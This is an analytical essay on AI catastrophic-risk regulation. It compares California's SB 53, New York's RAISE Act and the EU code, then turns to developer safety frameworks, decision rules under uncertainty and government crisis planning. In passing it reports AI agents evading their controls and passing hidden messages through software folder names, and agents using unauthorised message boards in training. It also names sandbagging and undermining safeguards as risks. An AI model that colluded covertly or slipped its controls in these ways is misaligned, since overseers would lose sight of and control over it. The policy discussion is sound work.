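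The third item leaves room for unspecified loss-of-control risks because it doesn't limit how or why a model evades control. However, the wording excludes great harm by a model that stays under control, unless the harm involves a weapon or a listed crime. The "single incident" rule also excludes Kasirzadeh's accumulative route. Three separate $400 million failures in a year would cost $1.2 billion, but none would reach the threshold.

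From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so officials have no matching duty to reconsider which dangers the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It replaced an earlier definition of harm with "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to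 Align More Closely with California* notes that the maximum penalties are now a tenth of what they were, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and three kinds of conduct as SB 53, but it gives New York more ways to respond to new dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. From 2028, the office will also publish an annual report in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the list of dangers.

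### Foreseeable to whom?

In negligence cases, courts generally decide whether a risk was "foreseeable" by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. A risk can therefore count as foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it, although a literal reading of the word would exclude it. If courts asked what the defendant actually foresaw, a company could reduce its duties by not looking for risks.

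Courts also have to decide how precise the foresight must be, and two well-known British decisions show that the answer can determine liability. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the vapour exploded, and he fell in and was severely burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable in 1963 because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. Two years earlier, the Privy Council had ruled on a case in which a ship spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. It held that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire because, on the evidence in that case, they could not have foreseen that the oil would burn on water, although they could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf.

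On this reasoning, a company may be responsible for a risk if its general kind was known, even if its specific form was not. Many people foresaw that agents might get around their controls, though nobody foresaw that they would pass messages in the names of software folders. A court that described the Hugging Face attack as agents getting around their controls would probably call it foreseeable. However, American judges don't have to follow the British cases, and an entirely new kind of danger would probably be unforeseeable under either country's law.

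What counts as foreseeable also changes. Since July 2026, no large developer can plausibly say that collusion among agents is unimaginable. If an agency publishes a scenario, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, companies will find it harder to claim afterwards that the event was unforeseeable. Unfortunately, companies also have a reason not to write down their own worries, because a memo about a danger is evidence that somebody foresaw it.

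The "foreseeable" test still covers more risks than some alternatives. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts it with an earlier version of New York's bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A disaster with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening can be foreseeable, but few people would call it a probable consequence.

The word "foreseeable" causes more trouble in the reporting rules. In both states, a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An unforeseeable risk doesn't meet the definition of "catastrophic risk", so a developer could argue that it need not report the resulting harm under this heading, however large. Another heading covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and it has no foreseeability test. An unforeseeable event that killed someone would therefore be reportable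 if control was lost, but one that caused only financial loss might not be.

It is fair to make companies guard only against harms they could have foreseen. But reporting something that has already happened takes no foresight, so legislators could drop the word "foreseeable" from the reporting rules without being unfair. The EU's definition partly does this by covering "actual" effects as well as reasonably foreseeable ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's safety chapter as a guide to testing against "a range of foreseeable harms". That description fits the four specified risks better than the open-ended testing, which is meant to find harms nobody foresaw.

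### A $400 million payments failure

A hypothetical case shows how differently the three texts work. Thousands of businesses in Europe and the United States use AI agents to manage their cash. The agents run on models from three developers, all large enough for the state laws to apply. When a transfer is slow, an agent splits it into smaller ones and sends them again. One Friday the payments system slows down, the agents start reacting to delays caused by other agents, and the extra transfers stop the system for two days. Businesses lose $400 million, but nobody is hurt. No agent breaks into any system, and every business can switch off its own agents at any time.

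| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it one of the listed dangers? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Is it large enough? | No fixed threshold | No, losses must exceed $1 billion | No, same threshold |
| Could another provision cover it? | Yes, the company's own search for risks | No obvious one | Possibly, through new reporting rules |
| Must the developers report it? | Probably, within 15 days | Probably not | Probably not |

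The case falls outside California's law because the harm is too small. The agents' conduct probably doesn't qualify either, since they committed none of the crimes the law lists and didn't evade anyone's control. A prosecutor could argue that flooding a payments system is a cyberattack, a term the law doesn't define, but the agents were only trying to pay bills. Some of the $400 million, such as sales that shops never made, might also not count as property loss.

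SB 53 covers the risk of an event as well as the event itself, so a developer would have to consider whether a worse version could cost more than $1 billion. It easily could, but the agents would still be doing what their users wanted, so the conduct test would exclude that version too.

The result is the same in New York, whose law explicitly lets developers argue that someone else was responsible. All three developers could argue this sincerely, because no single developer's agents would have stopped the system on their own. The new state office could still issue a regulation requiring reports of events like this one.

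The EU code covers this failure better. The failure doesn't clearly belong to any of the four specified risks, but the code's examples for the wider search include critical infrastructure and economic security, and its listed sources of risk include poor coordination between AI systems. A developer that searched properly should have considered something like it. The developer's best defence is that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Simple programs that keep resending failed requests have overloaded computer networks for decades, so the developer could argue that advanced AI added nothing new.

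Reporting would be slow even under the code. Companies have two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, but this system recovered, so the 15-day limit for serious harm to property is more likely to apply. The time limit starts only when a developer learns that its model was involved. Each developer would see its own agents sending a few extra transfers, which looks harmless. The operator of the payments system would see the whole pattern, but it isn't a signatory. Signatories have to make it easier for outsiders to report incidents to them or to the authorities, and in this case they would depend on the operator to make that report.

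If the agents had ignored their users' instructions to stop, both state laws would cover the conduct, but the losses would still fall below the $1 billion threshold, even with another $500 million added. If the agents had also caused a single death, the developers would have to report it as a loss of control. A lower financial threshold for reports, such as $100 million, would fix this inconsistency but create more paperwork. The $1 billion threshold could stay for the heavier duties.

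### What companies put in their own policies

In April 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its 2023 framework and dropped the search for "unknown-unknowns". Under the new version, OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means that someone can identify a causal path from an AI capability to severe harm. No one can identify such a path for an unspecified risk, so it fails this criterion by definition.

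OpenAI also created "research categories" for dangers that could become severe but don't yet meet all its criteria for tracking. The first ones included long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promised to study these dangers and develop ways to measure them, but it didn't set thresholds that would trigger safeguards, as it did for tracked dangers.

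In 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework defines systemic risk as including "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, and uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It addresses the four risk categories that the EU specifies. Its tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, except for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI has only begun to work out how to assess harmful manipulation.

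Under the framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice is well suited to uncertainty, but it works only for dangers that already have a threshold.

The framework mentions "structured processes" for identifying risks but doesn't explain how they would find a fifth category. OpenAI may still search more widely, since the document is a public summary. As a signatory of the EU code, the company must describe its search to the AI Office in confidence, but the public can't tell how serious that search is.

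Other developers have also worked mainly from lists. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and named cyber operations as an area to investigate before deciding on a threshold. A February 2026 rewrite introduced regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models, where staff can discuss dangers that have no threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Under both companies' policies, a danger gets a threshold only after the company has identified the capability that would produce it. Anthropic and Google have signed the EU code, so, like OpenAI, they must give the AI Office an account of a wider search for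 risks.

### Whether OpenAI gave anything up

There is a good case that OpenAI's 2023 promise to search for new risks was empty. Any competent safety team would follow outside research and monitor misuse anyway. OpenAI didn't specify how much work it would do or how it would judge success, so nobody could have shown that it broke the promise. The company published no additions to its four tracked categories in the 16 months before the second version. The research categories at least name something that staff can study and outsiders can ask about. They can also include dangers that nobody can measure yet, provided somebody can roughly describe them.

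However, the 2023 framework assigned someone to look for unknown dangers and gave them a way to report what they found. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May 2026. A team that had to report surprises every month might have told the leaders about this before July, though OpenAI could also have missed its significance, as it did with the outage on 4 July. The research categories don't replace that reporting process, because someone has to notice and name a danger before it can become a category.

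The second case is somewhat stronger. The vague wording was a reason to improve the search, for example by setting a minimum number of hours for open-ended testing and logging every candidate danger with the reason for rejecting it, both of which an outsider could check.

California's law now discourages companies from making such promises. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so a company that promises to search for unknown risks takes on a legal risk it could avoid by not promising. OpenAI made its decision five months before the governor signed SB 53, so the law can't explain that decision, but it does give the company a reason not to reverse it. The legislature could fix this by requiring every framework to include a search and setting a minimum amount of work for it, so that no company would gain by leaving it out.

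## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are missing

A law can make companies search for unknown dangers, but policymakers still have to decide what to do when the search is inconclusive. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies have had to apply to major regulations since 1981. It works well when analysts can put reasonably reliable probabilities on the harms. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that when they can't, decision science has no agreed method for dealing with catastrophe. It has several competing rules, which can give different answers from the same facts.

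### Three policies and three futures

Suppose a government can carry on as now, build safeguards while development continues, or halt work on more capable AI. It doesn't know whether, if everyone carried on as now, AI would prove manageable, cause a disaster that society recovers from, or cause one that society never recovers from.

The payoffs below are invented. Zero means that life stays as it is today.

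| Policy | AI is manageable | Recoverable disaster | Unrecoverable disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −60 | −1,000 |
| Build safeguards | 80 | 20 | −140 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −50 |

Safeguards lower the score by 20 points if AI is manageable, because they slow development. In the worst future, they reduce a permanent loss to a severe one that people survive. A halt gives up the benefits of AI and still loses 50 points in the worst future, because somebody may ignore it.

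The columns describe how bad the outcome is and leave out the mechanism, so they also cover events that Carpenter and colleagues would call unimagined. But the −140 is very hard to estimate because nobody knows how well safeguards would work against an unknown mechanism.

### Working through the rules

To find a policy's expected value, the minister multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. With rough probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%:

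- Carry on: 0.85 × 100 + 0.10 × (−60) + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 29
- Build safeguards: 0.85 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × (−140) = 63
- Halt: 0.85 × 0 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5

Safeguards are the best option by a wide margin. If the chance of a recoverable disaster stays at 10%, carrying on is best when the chance of an unrecoverable one is below about 1.1%, and a halt is best when it is above about 44%. The sceptics, who estimated 0.12%, and the worriers, who estimated 20%, would therefore choose different policies from this table.

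A minister with no probabilities might treat the three futures as equally likely. Safeguards then average −13.3 and a halt −16.7, so safeguards win narrowly. But if an adviser splits the unrecoverable disaster into a sudden version and a gradual one, with the same payoffs, each of the four futures gets a probability of one in four. Safeguards then average −45 and a halt −25, so the halt wins, even though nothing about the world has changed. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) calls the assumption of equal probabilities "essentially arbitrary", because people who know nothing about the odds have no reason to think them equal.

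Maximin avoids probabilities by comparing only the worst outcome of each policy and choosing the least bad. These outcomes are −1,000, −140 and −50, so the minister halts. The minister would still halt if safeguards brought 80,000 points in the manageable future instead of 80, because that is not the worst outcome for safeguards.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available in the same future. If AI is manageable, a government that halted gets 0 when it could have had 100, so its regret is 100. The minister picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

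| Policy | AI is manageable | Recoverable disaster | Unrecoverable disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 80 | 950 | 950 |
| Build safeguards | 20 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Halt | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The rule favours safeguards, but only because carrying on is also an option, even though nobody was going to choose it. If Parliament rules out carrying on, the best available result in the manageable future falls to 80. The largest regret from a halt then falls to 80, while the largest regret from safeguards stays at 90, so the minister halts instead.

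Robust satisficing means looking for a policy that is good enough in as many futures as possible. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023) recommends a version of this for AI policy in New Zealand, arguing that governments can't predict a single most likely future. If "good enough" means at least 10 points better than today, safeguards succeed in two of the three futures, carrying on succeeds in one, and a halt succeeds in none. If it means losing no more than 100 points, a halt succeeds in all three and the other policies succeed in two. The minister has to set the standard before seeing the results, or the rule can be used to justify almost any policy. In practice, analysts test a policy against hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Identifying those conditions is often more useful than the final choice.

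The precautionary principle comes in a weak and a strong form. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Under this version, the minister should build safeguards if giving up 20 points to avoid a possible loss of 860 counts as cost-effective.

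Environmentalists wrote a strong version of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. It calls for precautions even when nobody has established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents. Developers can't prove that AI is safe, with or without safeguards, so a minister who applies this version will halt AI development.

| Rule | Choice | A change that reverses it |
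|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Safeguards | Lower the chance of the worst future from 5% to 1%, and carrying on wins |
| Equal probabilities | Safeguards | Split the worst future in two, and a halt wins |
| Maximin | Halt | Let a halt's worst outcome fall from −50 to −150, and safeguards win |
| Minimax regret | Safeguards | Remove the option of carrying on, and a halt wins |
| Robust satisficing | Safeguards | Accept any loss up to 100, and a halt wins |
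| Weak precaution | Safeguards | Make safeguards too expensive to be cost-effective, and carrying on is allowed |
| Strong precaution | Halt | Count the risks of halting too, and no option is allowed |

Most of the rules agree on safeguards in this example, mainly because I gave safeguards that work fairly well.

If they only halved the loss in the worst future, to −500, they would still have the highest expected value, at 45. But their largest regret would rise to 450, and a minister using minimax regret would choose to halt.

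### When precaution forbids everything

The last row of the table gives Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that it leads "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A halt on AI might delay a cure for a disease or leave a country dependent on a rival's systems. Nobody can prove that these harms won't happen, so the principle also forbids the halt.

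Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so a new danger from AI worries them more than a disease that AI might have cured. They also focus on risks that come easily to mind, and think more about how bad an outcome would be than about how likely it is.

The objection works against a principle that covers every risk, however small, but it is weaker against one limited to catastrophic or irreversible harm. In the example, a halt loses at most 50 points and carrying on can lose 1,000, so a minister can treat them differently without contradiction. The paralysis returns only if a halt could also lead to catastrophe, for instance by leaving people without the AI they needed to stop a pandemic. That is possible, but whoever claims it has to make the case as carefully as sceptics ask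 people who fear AI to make theirs.

### When the worst case should decide

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions, including Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds.

The argument draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, later built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, most people would give up the extra $50 to avoid the possibility of being shot. Gardiner also requires the threat to be credible,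 so that people can't justify a policy merely by imagining a disaster.

AI clearly meets the last of Rawls's conditions if the danger is credible, and arguably the first. It doesn't meet the one about gains, since people care a great deal about better medicine and higher incomes. In place of that condition, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. In the example, moving from carrying on to safeguards loses 20 points in the good future and gains 860 in the worst. Moving from safeguards to a halt loses another 80 and gains only 90. A minister can see without any probabilities that the case for the first step is very strong and that the second is a close call.

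Economists have objected since the 1970s that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of a loss. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chooser knows the chance is slight. The objection therefore fails when people have no probabilities, though it has some force when they know, for example, that the chance lies between 0.02% and 0.05%.

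Sunstein also raises the problem of limited budgets. A government with 100 points to spend might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each costing 30 points to prevent. It could prevent three of them, but would then have only 10 points left for a flood that has a 90% chance of happening. So maximin can't be a general rule for a government with many responsibilities. Anyone who wants to use it for AI has to explain why AI deserves the money more than the other 19 possible catastrophes.

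The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that scores each policy by giving a weight to its worst outcome and the remaining weight to its best. Safeguards score higher than a halt with 40% on the worst outcome (−8 against −20), but lower with 50% (−30 against −25). The preferred policy changes at about 47%. Research on AI could not show which side of 47% is right, because the weight measures how cautious the minister is.

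Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to "wait and learn", and he names AI as one such case. He also asks regulators to consider the best cases, which might include "miracles". That advice supports safeguards more than a halt, unless the safeguards are unlikely to work.

### Paying to keep options open

Caution can also be justified without pessimism. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can still build after waiting a year, but can't get the wilderness back after building. So even an owner who is indifferent to risk should pay something to wait if they expect to learn something useful in the meantime. Economists call this benefit of waiting option value.

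In the example, suppose the government halts temporarily while researchers find out which future it faces. It can then carry on if AI is manageable, build safeguards if the danger is recoverable, and stay halted if it isn't. At the original probabilities, this is worth:

0.85 × 100 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × (−50) = 84.5

Building safeguards immediately is worth 63, so the government should be willing to lose up to 21.5 points by delaying. If the research has only an even chance of success, and the government otherwise falls back on safeguards, the delay is worth half as much, or 10.75. A five-year pause that loses 3 points a year, or 15 in total, would be worthwhile in the first case but not the second.

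So the argument for a pause depends heavily on what people would learn during it. Irving worried that the decisive evidence about superhuman AI would come only from building it. If that is right, people would learn less from a pause than its supporters hope, though they could still use the time to improve safeguards.

Restricting a technology and allowing it can both have irreversible effects. If a halt delays a treatment, lifting it later won't bring back patients who died waiting. Rules can also be hard to reverse once companies and officials have organised their work around them. White House guidance in force until 2023 told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but also warned them that delay has costs.

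### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Expected value has a weakness of its own when the possible harm is enormous. In the example, the chance of an unrecoverable disaster above which safeguards beat carrying on is:

10 ÷ (*L* − 120)

*L* is the loss from carrying on in the worst future. If *L* is 1,000, the threshold is about 1.1%. Someone who counts the future generations that would never be born might put *L* at a million, which lowers the threshold to about 1 in 100,000. If *L* is a trillion, the threshold is 1 in 100 billion. Nobody can tell a chance that small from zero, so the decision then depends on the guess about the size of the loss.

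Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value.

A milder version can arise with ordinary losses. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion. Each adds $10 billion to the expected loss, and so does every further step, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. Statisticians call such a distribution "fat-tailed", and they often find it hard to tell how fat a tail is because the data contain so few extreme events.

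One remedy is to cap the loss, so that no outcome counts as worse than, say, −1,000. This defeats the mugger's argument, but it also means that a disaster that kills everyone may count as no worse than one that kills half. Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, as the older UK rules did for risks below 1 in 100,000 a year. But people can get under a cut-off by dividing a risk into pieces. A thousand separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a one-in-a-million chance, add up to a chance of about one in a thousand. A government that uses a cut-off for unspecified risks should therefore apply it to their combined probability.

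Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible is probably the best protection. Under it, people must give reasons to believe in a danger before they include it in any calculation, which excludes Pascal's mugger because he gives no reasons.

### Who has to prove what

Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so assigning the burden sets the policy for cases in which nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. In those cases, a developer carries on if regulators have to show that its model is dangerous, but stops if it has to show that the model is safe.

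Thalidomide, a sedative that some doctors gave for morning sickness, shows why this matters for unspecified risks. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, many of them in Germany. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better safety data. She had held it back for over a year when doctors linked it to birth defects. She could do this without naming the harm because the law required the company to show that the drug was safe.

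The burden doesn't have to be all or nothing. Take only the manageable and unrecoverable futures, and compare carrying on with a halt. Carrying on gains 100 points in one and loses 950 in the other, so it is better if:

(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 950

This holds when *p*, the chance of the unrecoverable future, is below about 9.5%. A regulator could ask developers to show that *p* is below this limit, which is far easier than proving that it is zero. If the loss were ten times larger, the limit would be about 1%.

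### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon proposed placing the burden of proof on developers, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Their proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

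Signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. On either reading, it is narrower than the halt in the example, because developers could continue to work on less capable AI.

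Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the statement against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira. Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", in which independent experts would weigh a company's evidence of benefits and harms before release. Ball prefers to let standards develop from experience, with courts making companies pay for the harm they cause. He concedes that lawsuits don't work for the most extreme risks, since a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

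Much of the disagreement between Ball and Tegmark is about probabilities. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90% if superintelligence remains unregulated. With those numbers in the example, maximizing expected value would lead Ball to carry on and Tegmark to halt, so they could use the same rule and still reach opposite decisions.

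Critics have three main replies to the statement. The first concerns lost benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people now have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when:

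(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. At 97%, people would be trading 40 years of life for a 3% chance of 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would take that bet for themselves. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, as Bostrom makes clear, and compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best wait is typically a few years, and longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The 97% figure is therefore an argument against a permanent ban but not against a short one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and so has more to lose from a delay than most people.

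The second reply is that rivals won't stop. If another country builds the dangerous system anyway, all three policies in the example have the same worst outcome, −1,000, and maximin no longer gives a reason to halt. Ball doubts that countries would cooperate, and thinks a country that slowed down alone would lose a great deal. Tegmark answers that China's leaders like control too much to let a company build something that could overthrow them. That is plausible, but his evidence is mostly a second-hand account of a meeting between Elon Musk and Chinese officials. The leaders' desire for control would also help only if they shared his view of the risk. A halt is much easier to defend if countries can check that others are complying.

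The third reply is that nobody could meet the condition. Ball argues that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a prohibition would have to exempt some approved group, which would then have a dangerous monopoly. He also expects that by about 2030 some systems will solve the main open problems in mathematics and speed up AI research without threatening anyone, and he fears a law would ban them. Tegmark replies that a law needn't define superintelligence, only the harms that companies must show they have prevented.

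Mowshowitz signed the statement, but he writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He reads the statement as asking developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That is more reasonable than requiring proof, but the statement doesn't specify what level is acceptable or how many scientists make a consensus. The split among researchers at Mila shows that even colleagues may not agree.

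Public support is easier to measure, though people can misread the results. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. Tegmark makes a larger claim, that 95% don't want a race to build it. This seems to come from the finding that only 5% support unregulated development, but people who want regulation could also want a race.

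Tegmark said in the debate that he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. Ball said he would be open to guarantees based on testing, depending on the details. Nuclear engineers can calculate how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour, as the AI Security Institute warned in its letter. Until someone does, even Tegmark's light requirement would effectively ban any system capable enough to need it.

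## Preparing measures that work whatever the mechanism

In the example with three policies, safeguards cut the worst loss from 1,000 points to 140, but the minister never had to decide what the safeguards were. Choosing them is hard when nobody knows what will go wrong, because most safeguards protect against a specific threat. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does not help when AI agents flood a payments system. Planners can instead ask what a government would need to be able to do in an emergency, such as shut down a model or run hospitals without one, and prepare whatever would be useful in many different emergencies.

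### The wrong pandemic

British planning before Covid-19 shows how much depends on which emergencies planners consider. The 2019 national risk assessment included an influenza pandemic in which 32.8 million people fell ill and 820,000 died. It also included a new infectious disease, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which caused 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. It had no scenario for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, as Covid-19 did. The National (2024) puts Covid-19 deaths in Britain at about 230,000.

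Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. Officials assumed that an influenza pandemic would make huge numbers of people ill, and gave little thought to preventing this. For a smaller outbreak, they assumed that basic contact tracing would be enough. As a result, nobody properly considered whether the country could trace contacts during a pandemic, and it had no tracing system it could scale up. When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

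It was reasonable to worry about influenza, which Hallett still considers the greatest pandemic risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. Officials were meant to use the scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, then adapt those capabilities to whatever happened. Some researchers now propose a similar approach for AI. The government's approach failed in 2020 because the scenarios were too few and too different to reveal the missing capability. Hammond said the secretariat didn't have the capacity to work through more of them, but working through one more would have been a very small burden compared with what followed.

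### Rating capabilities against scenarios

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply to AI a method that defence planners have used since the early 2000s. They begin with four classes of threat and ask three either-or questions about each.

| Threat class | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in few hands or many? Is the harm tangible or intangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
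| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is the AI in few hands or many? |
| AI and cyber security | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the AI in few hands or many? Does it act without human approval? |

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one. When several fitted, they chose the most severe. The design calls for 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations probably still have no scenario.

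This procedure helps by making planners consider combinations they might otherwise skip. The $400 million payments failure, which fell outside both American state laws, would fit under cyber security as a case in which nobody intends harm, many parties have the AI, and it acts without approval.

The researchers then list 65 capabilities that a government might need. Each is an action on a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. Raters go through a scenario in time order and give each capability five ratings, based on the earliest moment when it is needed, it could reach its target, and a well-meaning government would know to use it.

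| Rating | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government put it together in time, without preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it do? | 1 to 3 |

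The ratings don't include a probability. They are also not combined into one total, so a government can apply whichever decision rule it prefers to the same table. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario where it is applicable, its effectiveness is at least 2, and its externalities are no more than 2. Under the worst-case rule, it earns points only in scenarios that could end in human extinction or something comparable, and only if it is necessary and at least partly effective.

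Suppose planners rate two capabilities against four scenarios, one of which could end in extinction. Calling together the responsible agencies helps somewhat in all four and takes only staff time, so it scores 4 under the no-regret rule. Cutting off computing power would stop the extinction scenario at a significant cost. It would also work in a second scenario, but would do lasting damage to hospitals that use the same data centres. It wouldn't help in the other two, so it scores 1 under the same rule. If both capabilities are necessary in the extinction scenario, each scores 1 under the worst-case rule, so a government that cares only about extinction should want both.

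The name "no-regret" makes the rule sound slightly better than it is, because the rule accepts side effects that the researchers call "significant". The worst-case rule sets no limit on side effects. The lack of a limit matters because emergency measures can be very costly. Hallett quotes officials who noted in 2022 that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that no one had assessed that risk in advance.

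### What the pilot found

So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The team members did the rating themselves and treat the results as tentative.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked first or nearly first under most of the rules. If that holds up in a larger study, a government could start on both before ministers agree about how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counts only measures able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use, the highest share of any measure.

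Coordination may have scored high partly because the researchers defined it broadly. "Mobilise institutions" covers so many possible actions that at least one would help in nearly any emergency, while "cut off computing power" is a single action that would not help in some. If planners split mobilisation into ten precise tasks, each would apply to fewer scenarios. The ranking is therefore a good reason to work on coordination, but poor evidence that coordination matters more than containment.

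The researchers judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. They put the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. They put it lower for biology (38%) and cyber security (36%), where existing institutions could meet some of the need.

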